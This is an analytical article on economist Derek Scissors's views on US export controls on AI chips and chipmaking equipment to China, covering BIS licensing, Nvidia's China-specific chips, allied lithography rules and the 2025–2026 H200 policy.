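# Derek Scissors on semiconductor and AI chip export controls against China

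## Scissors's case for partial decoupling before October 2022

Derek Scissors is an economist at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, who studies the Chinese and Indian economies and US economic relations with Asia. He favours "partial decoupling" from China, in which the United States would cut some economic ties, chiefly those that help China acquire important technologies, and leave others alone. This idea overlaps most directly with government policy on semiconductors. In October 2022 the US government began to restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips, which companies use to train artificial intelligence, and of the machines that make them. Scissors was already arguing for partial decoupling before those rules, but in early 2022 he talked more about money and medicines than about chips.

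Scissors studied economics at Michigan and Chicago and earned a doctorate in international political economy at Stanford. Before joining AEI, he was a senior research fellow at the Heritage Foundation and an adjunct professor at George Washington University. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography, *Derek Scissors* (2024), also lists him as chief economist of the China Beige Book, which supplies data on China's economy. Since 2008 he has written that China gave up on market reform and is sliding towards stagnation, a view that shapes what he thinks Chinese technology policy can achieve.

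Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report annually on the security implications of trade with China. According to the Commission's *Former Commission Members*, Scissors was a member for the 2021 and 2022 reports. He returned as a witness in May 2024 and still writes for AEI. In *Last Chance for Republicans on China*, published in November 2026, he urged the party to pass serious China legislation before a new Congress arrived.

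### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules and grants licences.

An exporter first checks whether the product is on the Commerce Control List and, if so, whether the control applies to the destination country. Products not on the list are classed as EAR99 and ordinarily need no licence. The exporter then checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that act, or might act, against American security or foreign policy interests. A product that could go to most customers in China without a licence may still need one if the buyer is listed.

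Most US exports to China never go through licensing. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), put US exports to China in 2020 at $124.6 billion. Products on the control list made up $22.6 billion of that, and only $478 million of those were exported under a licence.

When an exporter applies, BIS reviews the application together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee whose chair, a BIS official, decides most cases alone. An agency that objects can appeal to higher committees and finally to the president. According to a report by the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, fewer than 1% of the more than 41,000 applications in fiscal year 2021 reached the Operating Committee.

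A control on a product applies to every customer in the country, including those unknown to US officials, but manufacturers can still freely sell anything just below the technical threshold. A control on a buyer can cover everything a company purchases, down to ordinary components, but it applies only to the names on the list. For example, after the US government listed the Beijing company of SenseTime, a Chinese maker of AI surveillance systems, SenseTime told investors that the listing had done it no material harm, and its lawyer concluded that the restriction applied only to that unit.

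A listing requires exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning exports. BIS publishes the policy it will use to judge applications, usually a "presumption of denial", which neither the statute nor the regulations define.

### What he would cut and what he would keep

Scissors explained his reasoning in *Derek Scissors on the Case for Partial Decoupling*, a March 2022 interview with O'Brien for the business magazine The Wire China. He does not believe that state-led technology can rescue Chinese growth, because the country has too much debt, is ageing too fast and is too big. One major innovation can sustain Israel, with nine million people, for a year, but China would need more innovations than officials could direct. He thinks a state can, however, spend its way to a particular capability, such as space power or machine learning. If he is right on both points, the United States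 has little reason to fear Chinese prosperity itself but good reason to worry about a short list of technologies, which is why the decoupling he proposes is partial.

Scissors's first candidate for decoupling was supply chains for critical goods, and he named medical supplies, medical equipment and the active ingredients of drugs. He would move three or four supply chains out of China, not thirty, and he did not count low-end semiconductors as critical. He said that moving these supply chains was not his personal priority.

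Scissors said much more about American investment in China. He said that during Donald Trump's first term, the stock of US portfolio investment there (holdings of shares and bonds) rose from $368 billion to $1.15 trillion, which he thought far outweighed any effect of the tariffs. He called the administration's toughness on China a fraud and thought Joe Biden's administration had improved nothing. He objected that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can stop a Chinese company from buying American technology, yet nothing stopped American investors from funding the development of the same technology in China. Two years later, in *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*, Scissors (2024) applied this point to chips, saying that taxpayers were subsidising semiconductor plants at home while American investors put money into semiconductor production in China.

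Scissors's partial decoupling would leave large economic ties in place. He did not object to investment in Chinese consumer products, even at another $150 billion a year, or to investment in elder care, which he expected to become the world's biggest market of its kind.

He conceded that all this "will be costly" but put no figure on it. He still favored partial decoupling, saying "we're going to be sorry if we don't do it". He said companies that resisted moving critical supply chains "need to shut up". He thought complete decoupling would be very painful and that Washington would be foolish to start it, though a war over Taiwan could force it on both countries.

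A month after the interview, *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, Bateman's report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described a weakness in such positions. Many of the people Bateman talked to in Washington wanted some separation, but not enough to hurt the United States. Bateman agreed with them but called the answer vague, since it left open whether to cut 15 percent of technological ties or 85, and which technologies to cut off. Further questions revealed less clarity and agreement. Scissors gives better examples but is no clearer on the rule for choosing them. "We can fight over what's critical," he told O'Brien. Although later debate has linked him to chip controls, he did not mention advanced chips or chipmaking machines in the interview, and his complaint about exports concerned a wider class of goods.

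### Commerce, and who should move first

That class was "foundational" technology. In 2018 Congress had told the executive branch to find and control both emerging technologies, whose importance is still uncertain, and foundational ones, whose importance is already fairly clear. By Scissors's count, Commerce had taken several dozen actions on emerging technologies in three and a half years and none on foundational ones. The Congressional Research Service also reported that month that there were few new controls and, for foundational technologies, only a proposed approach. The House committee's staff later also counted no actions on foundational technologies.

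According to Scissors, the Commerce Department's defence was that controls without allied cooperation would only lose business for American firms. He thought Washington had to act first, because allies would never move until it had shown that it was willing to bear a cost. Leadership, in his view, could not consist of gathering twenty countries and asking for their opinions. He cited CFIUS as a precedent. After the United States strengthened its own investment reviews, several other countries, some of them European, set up reviews modelled on the American ones.

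Investment screening is a weaker precedent than Scissors makes it sound. Screening protects a country whatever its neighbours do, but a country that stops selling a machine to China loses the sale, and China can still get a comparable machine if a foreign competitor makes one. Commerce therefore had a real problem, at least for products with foreign substitutes. But waiting had produced nothing, and the Netherlands and Japan reached their agreement with Washington on chipmaking equipment in January 2023, after the United States had acted alone.

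Scissors also argued that the delay arose because Commerce "sees its primary job as protecting business for U.S. exporters". Some former officials agree. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, told the House committee much the same, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the bureau struggled to reconcile security with its department's mission to promote exports. These are judgements about motive from people who wanted stricter controls, and they don't easily fit with the fact that three other departments review the same licences.

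### Activity and ownership

The Wire China's summary of the interview also highlighted Scissors's view that what Chinese companies do matters, not who owns them. O'Brien had asked how American financial regulators should treat nominally private Chinese firms seeking investment. Scissors answered that the label was irrelevant. He favored investing in a state-owned enterprise that builds a solar-powered bus, but staying away from a private firm that is extending China's abilities in biotechnology.

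Scissors favored partial decoupling because he believes that any breakthrough a Chinese private firm makes in a sensitive technology belongs to the state, even if the government has left the firm alone for years. He prefers to call such firms "non-state" rather than "private" because they have no independent courts or press to turn to when a security ministry approaches them.

A test based on activity is partly compatible with restricting whole companies. Scissors was content to blacklist firms involved in harming US foreign policy interests, so a company's activities can justify restricting everything it buys. But for large companies that do many things, the test would seem to call for blocking only the goods used in sensitive work, since their other work is harmless.

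Yet his premise that the Chinese government can claim any firm's breakthrough supports broader controls. Such a government can also move an imported machine from a harmless division to a sensitive one, or from a company that is off the Entity List to one that is on it. That is a reason for listings to cover entire corporate groups, and probably for countrywide product controls as well, because no list of names would ever be long enough. Scissors did not take the argument that far with O'Brien, but the House committee's staff did. They recommended that officials presume every Chinese entity will divert technology to military or surveillance uses, that a listing cover the company's whole corporate network, and that BIS refuse all exports to China of products it controls for national security reasons.

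### Huawei and SMIC under licence

Scissors told O'Brien that the export control system had "leaks". He named no companies, but two well-documented cases show what a leak could look like. The telecommunications company Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, both kept buying after BIS added them to the Entity List, Huawei in May 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

Under its licensing policy for Huawei, BIS presumed denial only for items capable of supporting 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Suppliers could still obtain licences for some other goods. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy* (2023), Reuters reported in August 2021 that licences had been approved for chips used in vehicle screens and sensors. But from August 2020 BIS also restricted Huawei's access to chips that foreign factories made with US-controlled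 equipment or software.

For SMIC, the presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely" required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Smaller figures denote more advanced manufacturing generations. A machine that could make both 14-nanometre and 10-nanometre chips was not uniquely required for the latter, so the presumption did not apply to it. Michael McCaul, later chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that the wording might produce few restrictions or none, and repeated the warning in the committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024).

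Both policies, in effect, restrict the dangerous line of work and leave the company free to apply for the rest, which is close to what Scissors recommended for investors. If he regards the result as a leak, he needs a stricter principle for exports than the one he gave O'Brien.

In October 2021 the committee released BIS's decisions on Huawei and SMIC from 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, which covered the end of the Trump administration and the start of Biden's. The Congressional Research Service reported the main figures, and the law firm Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* added figures for applications and denials.

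| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 | 1 |

The approvals came to about $103 billion in less than six months, while all US exports to China in 2020 came to $124.6 billion. The comparison is rough, because licences can also cover goods that pass through third countries, but it makes it very unlikely that the two companies bought close to $103 billion of goods in that time.

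The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), written for a later batch of data, explains why the dollar values of approved licences are so high. A licence permits sales, generally for four years, and the exporter estimates at the outset how much it hopes to ship in that time. Many exporters never use the full amount. The listed company may be only an intermediary, and BIS can attach conditions that the totals don't reflect.

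The low number of denials also needs careful interpretation, because exporters read the published policy and mostly apply for what it allows. A bureau with a strict policy could therefore show few refusals too. Applications that BIS returned without action, nearly $30 billion worth in Huawei's case, may include some that the exporter withdrew after sensing opposition. The wording of the policies is better evidence for Scissors's complaint than the totals. For example, BIS named SMIC a security concern but did not apply its presumption of denial to any machine that could also make an older generation of chip.

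## His response to the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

In October 2022 BIS set technical limits on the advanced chips that any buyer in China could get, instead of deciding company by company. Scissors did not object to the aim, but when he testified to Congress seven months later, he complained that the rule was still unfinished and that South Korea was exempt from it.

### The October 2022 rule

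The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied to advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. A chip needed a licence if it had both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and a data transfer rate to and from other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Transfer speed matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave those chips idle part of the time.

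The US government could do this alone. American companies design more than 90 percent of the AI chips in Chinese data centres, according to *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The equipment controls, described in CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* as perhaps the most critical part, were more complicated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send certain listed machines anywhere in China. In a public briefing, BIS (2022) described these machines as essential for making high-end chips and available only from the United States. BIS also restricted almost any American product if the seller knew it would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, which for processors meant the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer. Chinese factories often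 had other suppliers for the products this second rule covered, mainly in Japan and the Netherlands.

BIS also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List by extending them to foreign-made goods under the foreign direct product rule, as it had done with Huawei in 2020. Without that extension, an ordinary listing may not cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and ships straight to China.

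### What Scissors told Congress in May 2023

At a hearing of a House subcommittee on the Indo-Pacific on 18 May 2023, Scissors called the Biden administration extremely hesitant (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression*, hearing transcript, 2023). He said the Commerce Department had issued chip controls but no final version, and was still negotiating with Seoul. "South Korea is currently exempt from those chip controls, which undermines their purpose," he said. He also said the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had first ignored foundational technology and then set it aside.

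The lack of a final version of the October 2022 rule mattered less than Scissors implied, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued it as an "interim final rule", which binds exporters while the agency collects comments. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which updated it, was also an interim final rule.

He had a better case on South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix make many of their memory chips in China, and BIS had given them a year's permission to keep importing equipment. The exemption covered particular factories, not a whole country, but it still put advanced machines in China, under a government that, according to the written statement by Scissors (2023), coerces foreign companies into giving up their technology. But stopping the shipments could have hurt an ally's two biggest chipmakers more than it hurt China. In October 2023 BIS made the permission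 indefinite, moving policy away from Scissors's position on the one specific defect he had named.

David Feith, a former State Department official who testified with him, viewed the rule more favorably than Scissors did. Feith called the new controls a step in the right direction and thought that, with diligent enforcement, they could keep China dependent on foreign chips. He also wanted the U.S. government to worry about older chips used in cars and infrastructure, whereas Scissors had told O'Brien a year earlier that low-end semiconductors were not critical.

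A public assessment by Scissors of the October 2023 rule is hard to find, so the best evidence of his view is this testimony and his later remarks on enforcement.

### Nvidia's chips and the October 2023 rule

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992. It transfers data at 600 GB/s. It therefore met both limits, and Nvidia needed a licence to sell it in China.

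Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. It computes just as fast, but it needed no licence because it fell below one of the two limits. In a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*, the company said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia later slowed the links of its newer H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800.

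BIS came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. BIS took a year to act on that, and Chinese companies could buy the H800 in the meantime. Gregory Allen of CSIS blamed the way the government makes decisions. Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025) reported that he told Congress officials argue over whether to launch a surprise attack or no attack, then compromise on an attack without the surprise.

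In October 2023 BIS stopped considering data-transfer speed, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. Li (2023), citing a company filing, reported that the government applied this rule to Nvidia immediately and that it affected the A100, H100, A800, H800 and L40S.

BIS also introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could have sold smaller chips, each scoring below 4,800, for the buyer to combine. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 2,400 and had a density of at least 1.6, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 3.2.

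Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9.

| Chip | Score | Data transfer | Density | Licence needed under 2022 rule | Licence needed under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
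| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 2.9 | No | No |

The new limits did constrain Nvidia. The H20 is a full-size chip with less than half the A100's computing score, but its links are faster than the A100's because BIS no longer limited them. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) had interpreted the rule as a signal to chip designers that making high-performance chips for China was not worthwhile, since the rules would be extended to cover them. Nvidia evidently still thought it worthwhile, and Washington did not restrict the H20 until 2025.

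### Restricting companies instead of chips

If a restriction covers everything a company buys, a seller cannot avoid it by slowing down a chip, so the A100, A800 and H20 would all need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this method alongside the new thresholds. Its *Entity List Additions* (2023) named 13 more Chinese entities, the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries. According to Rhodium Group, BIS applied both a presumption of denial and the foreign direct product rule to them.

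However, Nvidia's biggest Chinese customers were internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which were not on the Entity List. An entity-wide restriction would have kept the A800 from them only if Washington had been willing to list China's largest technology companies and accept the commercial damage.

Listed companies can also get around a listing by changing their names, forming partnerships or moving, a former senior Commerce official told the House Select Committee on China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Needs ‘Precision’ Controls, Not ‘Meat Cleaver’ Entity List Approach* (2023). Magnier's *US should tighten restrictions on China’s access to key technologies* reports a similar complaint from a former Trump administration official about shell companies and subsidiaries. Listings can also be slow. BIS listed Inspur Group, a large server maker, in March 2023 but did not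 add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

The October 2023 rule dealt with part of this problem. BIS began requiring a licence to sell chips above the thresholds to any company whose parent was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer buy an A100 without a licence, but it could still buy an H20. Thresholds and listings therefore each cover some of the other's gaps.

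Scissors came closest to endorsing entity-wide restrictions in the May 2023 hearing, when Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, asked about his bill on Chinese military and surveillance companies. Barr wanted to combine four lists kept by the Defense, Treasury and Commerce departments, including the Entity List, and have the Treasury sanction every company on them. He was mainly concerned about American investors holding these companies' shares. Scissors called the approach an excellent first step. He complained that the US government declares a company unfit to do business with, then grants suppliers licences to sell to it and allows American investment to reach it.

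That complaint would justify ending all chip sales to listed companies, but Scissors did not propose this in the hearing. He backed financial sanctions on named companies but said they would not solve everything, because there were still "critical technologies to consider", which he called a difficult debate. He therefore seems to want controls on both companies and technologies, but he has not said where the technology limits should be.

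### Licensing and enforcement, 2022 to 2024

Scissors told Barr that the Entity List "is a licensing process". Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, agreed with the description but not with the criticism. "The Entity List is not a blanket embargo," he told Congress in February 2023, according to The Washington Times (2023). He said the Biden administration had added 160 Chinese companies to the list.

Critics of the bureau often point to its approval rate. Coalition for Prosperous America's *Biden's China Bans* quoted a witness who told Congress in May 2023 that BIS had approved 91% of applications to export controlled technology to China in 2022. This figure is weak evidence of leniency, for the same reasons that the Huawei and SMIC totals are.

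At an AEI event in July 2025, Scissors said of several administrations that he did not think "any firm has been punished sufficiently to deter them" from evading the rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese May Have Gained Export Control Leverage Over US, Expert Says* (2025). He said the rules don't matter without enforcement. He called Nvidia the most prominent example of a firm that had worked hard to "circumvent and evade" controls and faced no consequences.

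The best support for his general point is *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff called enforcement "a shadow of what it should be". The bureau's workload had grown sharply since 2010 while its funding had stayed mostly flat, and its main computer systems dated from 2006. It could not afford enough end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether a product is there and being used as the exporter promised.

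The staff attributed only part of this to a lack of money. BIS let semiconductor companies decide what their compliance programmes should contain and did not require outside reviews. It rarely charged companies with knowingly breaking the rules, and although it had admitted that fines should be larger, it had not imposed larger ones. The investigation began with American chips in Russian weapons and concentrated on AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, so it is only indirect evidence about AI chips in China. But the same bureau enforces both sets of rules, using the same computers.

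One case counts against Scissors's claim that nobody has faced a serious deterrent. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate, an American disk drive maker, $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives without a licence. The fine was the largest of its kind that BIS had ever imposed and, by the bureau's estimate, more than twice Seagate's profit from the sales. Whether it deterred anyone else is unknown, and a company that expects to escape detection most of the time might still think the risk worth taking.

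Nvidia is a poor example of the problem, at least for 2022 to 2024. CSET describes the chips Nvidia designed for China as legal. No fine could have stopped Nvidia from selling the A800, because the sale broke no rule. Scissors does not distinguish between circumventing a rule, which can be lawful, and evading it. The remedy for the A800 was a better rule, and BIS wrote one. Larger fines and more inspectors would help against companies that sell controlled chips in secret.

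### Japan and the Netherlands

Chipmaking equipment is harder for Washington to control than chips because American companies do not make all of it. Lithography machines, which project a circuit pattern onto silicon, are the most important case. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has not let it ship them to China. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the next best kind, deep ultraviolet immersion machines. A chipmaker can use these to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times, as SMIC did for a phone that Huawei released in August 2023. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, competes with American firms in other kinds of equipment.

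The three governments did not publish their January 2023 agreement, but Japan and the Netherlands changed their rules afterwards. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July. The Dutch requirement took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards. Chinese factories had almost a year after the American rule to place orders. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, although ASML said this was partly because it was catching up on old orders.

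In October 2023 the United States went further than the Dutch by claiming control over exports of some older ASML immersion machines if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own export licenses for those models.

This sequence fits Scissors's argument that Washington must act first. He repeated it to the subcommittee in May 2023, saying that allies "aren't going to rally to us" otherwise and that Japan would be very happy to see American leadership. He was talking about Chinese economic practices in general, not chip tools. In his written statement, Scissors called the European Union too slow and unwieldy to rely on as a group. The Netherlands is a member, but it decides its own export licences, so Washington could bargain with it directly.

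So if allies hold back, Scissors would have the United States go ahead and accept the cost. But the allies may have acted for a different reason from the one he gives. Washington had shown that it would claim legal control over Dutch machines with American parts, and the Dutch may have preferred to write their own rules. He did not tell the subcommittee whether he would use that kind of pressure. BIS has kept it available, widening the foreign direct product rule again in December 2024 (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*).

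Others are less confident about acting alone. Cordell Hull (2023), a former acting head of BIS, wrote that the United States can no longer keep a wide variety of goods from its adversaries by itself, and that controls must account for what foreign companies can supply. Matthew Reynolds of CSIS told the same hearing as Scissors that unilateral export controls can leave loopholes. ChinaTalk's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo* also argued that controls must be multilateral, but added that consulting other agencies, industry and foreign governments meant a full year between updates, during which China found the loopholes and stockpiled. Acting first makes most sense for products that only Americans make, or where Washington can realistically get the other suppliers to join soon afterwards.

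### A countrywide ban on lithography machines

AEI takes no institutional positions, and two of its other writers have since proposed a much broader control than any Scissors described to Congress. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) propose regulating lithography machines by what they can produce, not by what the buyer declares. They also propose a presumption of denial for lithography exports to all of China and restrictions on ASML's servicing of the immersion machines already there.

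Their plan addresses a weakness in both rules. An immersion machine bought to make 28-nanometre chips can also make 7-nanometre ones, so a control based on stated use relies on the buyer's honesty. A countrywide control also prevents buyers from evading it through shell companies and unlisted affiliates inside China. Limits on servicing would affect machines already in China, which an export ban can no longer reach, because they need spare parts and skilled maintenance to keep running well.

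The proposal follows from Scissors's belief that no Chinese company can refuse the state. It fits less well with his wish to cut only selected ties, because it would also affect factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

The main objection to controls this broad is that they lead Chinese factories to replace the suppliers covered by the rules. A think-tank report reposted by the Republic of Agora (2024) argued that unilateral American restrictions had "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools, with factories turning to domestic toolmakers and suppliers in third countries. This shift, the report argued, cost American companies sales and ultimately weakened American technological leadership.

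This objection is strongest for equipment that American firms sell in competition with foreign ones. Advanced lithography has no American supplier for foreign firms to replace, and if the Dutch and Japanese governments both joined a ban, no comparable foreign supplier would remain. China would have to build its own machines, which it is already trying to do. But without Dutch agreement, Fedasiuk and Torres's plan would use American law to stop a Dutch company from selling and servicing its own machines, and Japan would have to restrict Nikon as well.

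## Nvidia's sales to China, smuggling and the AI race, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under the October 2023 limits, and sold it to China until the Trump administration blocked it in April 2025. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed the decision. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would hand over 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences. He called the H20 "obsolete" and said he had first asked for 20%, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

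By then Chinese authorities were telling AI companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it without selling any under the new policy, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but less powerful than Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips. BIS put this into a rule on 13 January 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that BIS now considers applications for such exports case by case, whereas it previously presumed it would deny them. Exports to China may not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, and sellers must check their customers to prevent military use.

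Few H200s seem to have reached China under this policy. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate Democrat he understood that China had been unable to get them (Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*). According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, Nvidia has licences for limited quantities but reportedly expects no meaningful shipments soon because the US and Chinese governments both restrict the trade.

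### Fees and concessions

Scissors criticised the 15% arrangement as soon as Trump confirmed it. He told the Associated Press that it had no precedent, "probably because export taxes are unconstitutional", and that he did not expect it to last. If it did, he said, Washington would be risking national security for tax revenue, and he compared that to cutting the defence budget.

He was right about the form of the arrangement but wrong about the fee itself, which survived at a higher rate. In January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on US imports of H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. Combined with the new licensing rule, this amounts to a 25% fee on exporting the chips to China, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). The method is probably roundabout because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

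Scissors's comparison with the defence budget depends on the sales being harmful, which the fee alone doesn't prove. But the fee gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it might otherwise refuse.

In *Trump is placating China*, a Washington Post opinion article, Scissors and his AEI colleague Zack Cooper (2025) described the H200 decision as the latest in a series of concessions. In April 2025, China had responded to Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and American carmakers warned that their assembly lines might stop. Scissors and Cooper thought Washington should have expected the restrictions, since Beijing had long boasted about its reserves and had used export limits in earlier disputes.

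Lutnick partly confirmed their account when he told CNBC in July 2025 that the renewed H20 sales were linked to a trade agreement on rare-earth magnets. He also gave a strategic reason for the sales that month, but the link to magnets suggests that the administration might have allowed them without that reason.

### What Scissors fears China will gain

Scissors has said more about the knowledge China might gain from chips than about the computing power they provide. In the autumn of 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in a year or two, once it had better ones. Scissors replied that the bigger problem was technology transfer, according to the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*. He thought the United States did too little to stop intellectual property theft or to penalise companies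 that unlawfully passed on technology, and he feared that Americans were "helping the Chinese climb the ladder".

He had the same worry about the United Arab Emirates, which has large economic ties with China. Microsoft had just announced that it would ship 60,000 Nvidia chips there, including Blackwell models, under "stringent" safeguards. Scissors did not expect the Emirates to give China all the chips, but he thought China had already learned whatever it could from Nvidia's chips or would learn it in the Emirates.

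The computing power of 60,000 chips is a more obvious concern than what China could learn from their design, because a Chinese company could use that power to train AI models even if its engineers learned nothing. The chance to study the chips is not a strong reason to restrict sales. If China has already learned what it can, blocking another shipment protects little, and knowing how a Blackwell chip works doesn't give a Chinese factory the lithography machines needed to make one.

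Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, proposed a more practical test in the same article. He would compare a chip with the best Huawei can make, rather than with Nvidia's newest model, and block its sale to China if it is much better. The H200 would probably fail this test, since the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) calls it a significant step up from what China can get domestically.

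China is severely short of computing power. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that, by one think tank's estimates, the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as many. On these figures, even modest sales of American chips could add a lot to China's supply.

### Lutnick's addiction argument

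Lutnick also argued on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". The stack is the chips and the software that programmers use to run them. Developers who had written code for Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch to Huawei's, and Huawei would lose the customers it needs to improve its own. According to Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, Lutnick called the H20 only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. In this view, Washington could keep China dependent without selling it Nvidia's best chips.

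Scissors argued in "US-China: You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab", an article AEI published on 16 November 2026, that China would depend on American chips only until it could make its own. This follows from his older view that the Chinese state can acquire a particular capability by spending enough on it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* made much the same objection to the H20 decision, arguing that the plan to keep China dependent on American chips did not fit Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

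The Chinese government has mostly behaved as Scissors would predict. Its official guidance stopped Chinese technology companies from buying the H20, although Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, had told Gordon in August 2025 that they needed Nvidia's chips and that guidance would not stop them buying. Within a week of Trump's H200 announcement, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the policy, said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). Beijing later approved some H200 imports, but with limits meant to protect its push for self-reliance, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*.

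Lutnick was probably right that Chinese developers want American technology. Feith noted that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Alibaba also agreed to become the main customer of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. It is the government that wants its own lab, but Scissors's metaphor treats the government and the developers as one person.

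Scissors can reply that no Chinese company can refuse the state. The H20 case supports him, but the demand for chips abroad complicates his argument. Beijing could reserve the home market for Huawei while Chinese AI companies rent American computing power in other countries. China would then get some of the benefits of both policies, and Washington would gain little of the influence Lutnick hoped for.

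### Whether controls speed up China's chipmakers

Critics of the controls argue that they help China build its own chip industry. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, says in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that Chinese buyers would prefer American chips, but that when they cannot get them, Chinese firms innovate to fill the gap. ITIF argues that Beijing's September 2025 ban on purchases of Nvidia products shows that the American ban had been doing what China wanted.

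The ban also weakens ITIF's case for selling. Beijing imposed it after Washington had relaxed its controls, so Beijing would have protected Huawei from American competition with or without those controls. Critics can still say that the 2022 controls made Beijing so determined to become self-sufficient that a reversal in 2025 came too late. CSIS does say that the controls led China to accelerate its efforts towards self-sufficiency, but this implies that those efforts had already begun.

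The loss to Nvidia is easier to establish. Nvidia had 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2022 and none of it three years later, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times, which blamed American controls and Chinese restrictions together. The lost sales would have helped pay for Nvidia's research. Bill Reinsch of CSIS described the earlier American policy to the Washington Examiner as "run-faster", which meant selling China older chips and investing the proceeds in better ones.

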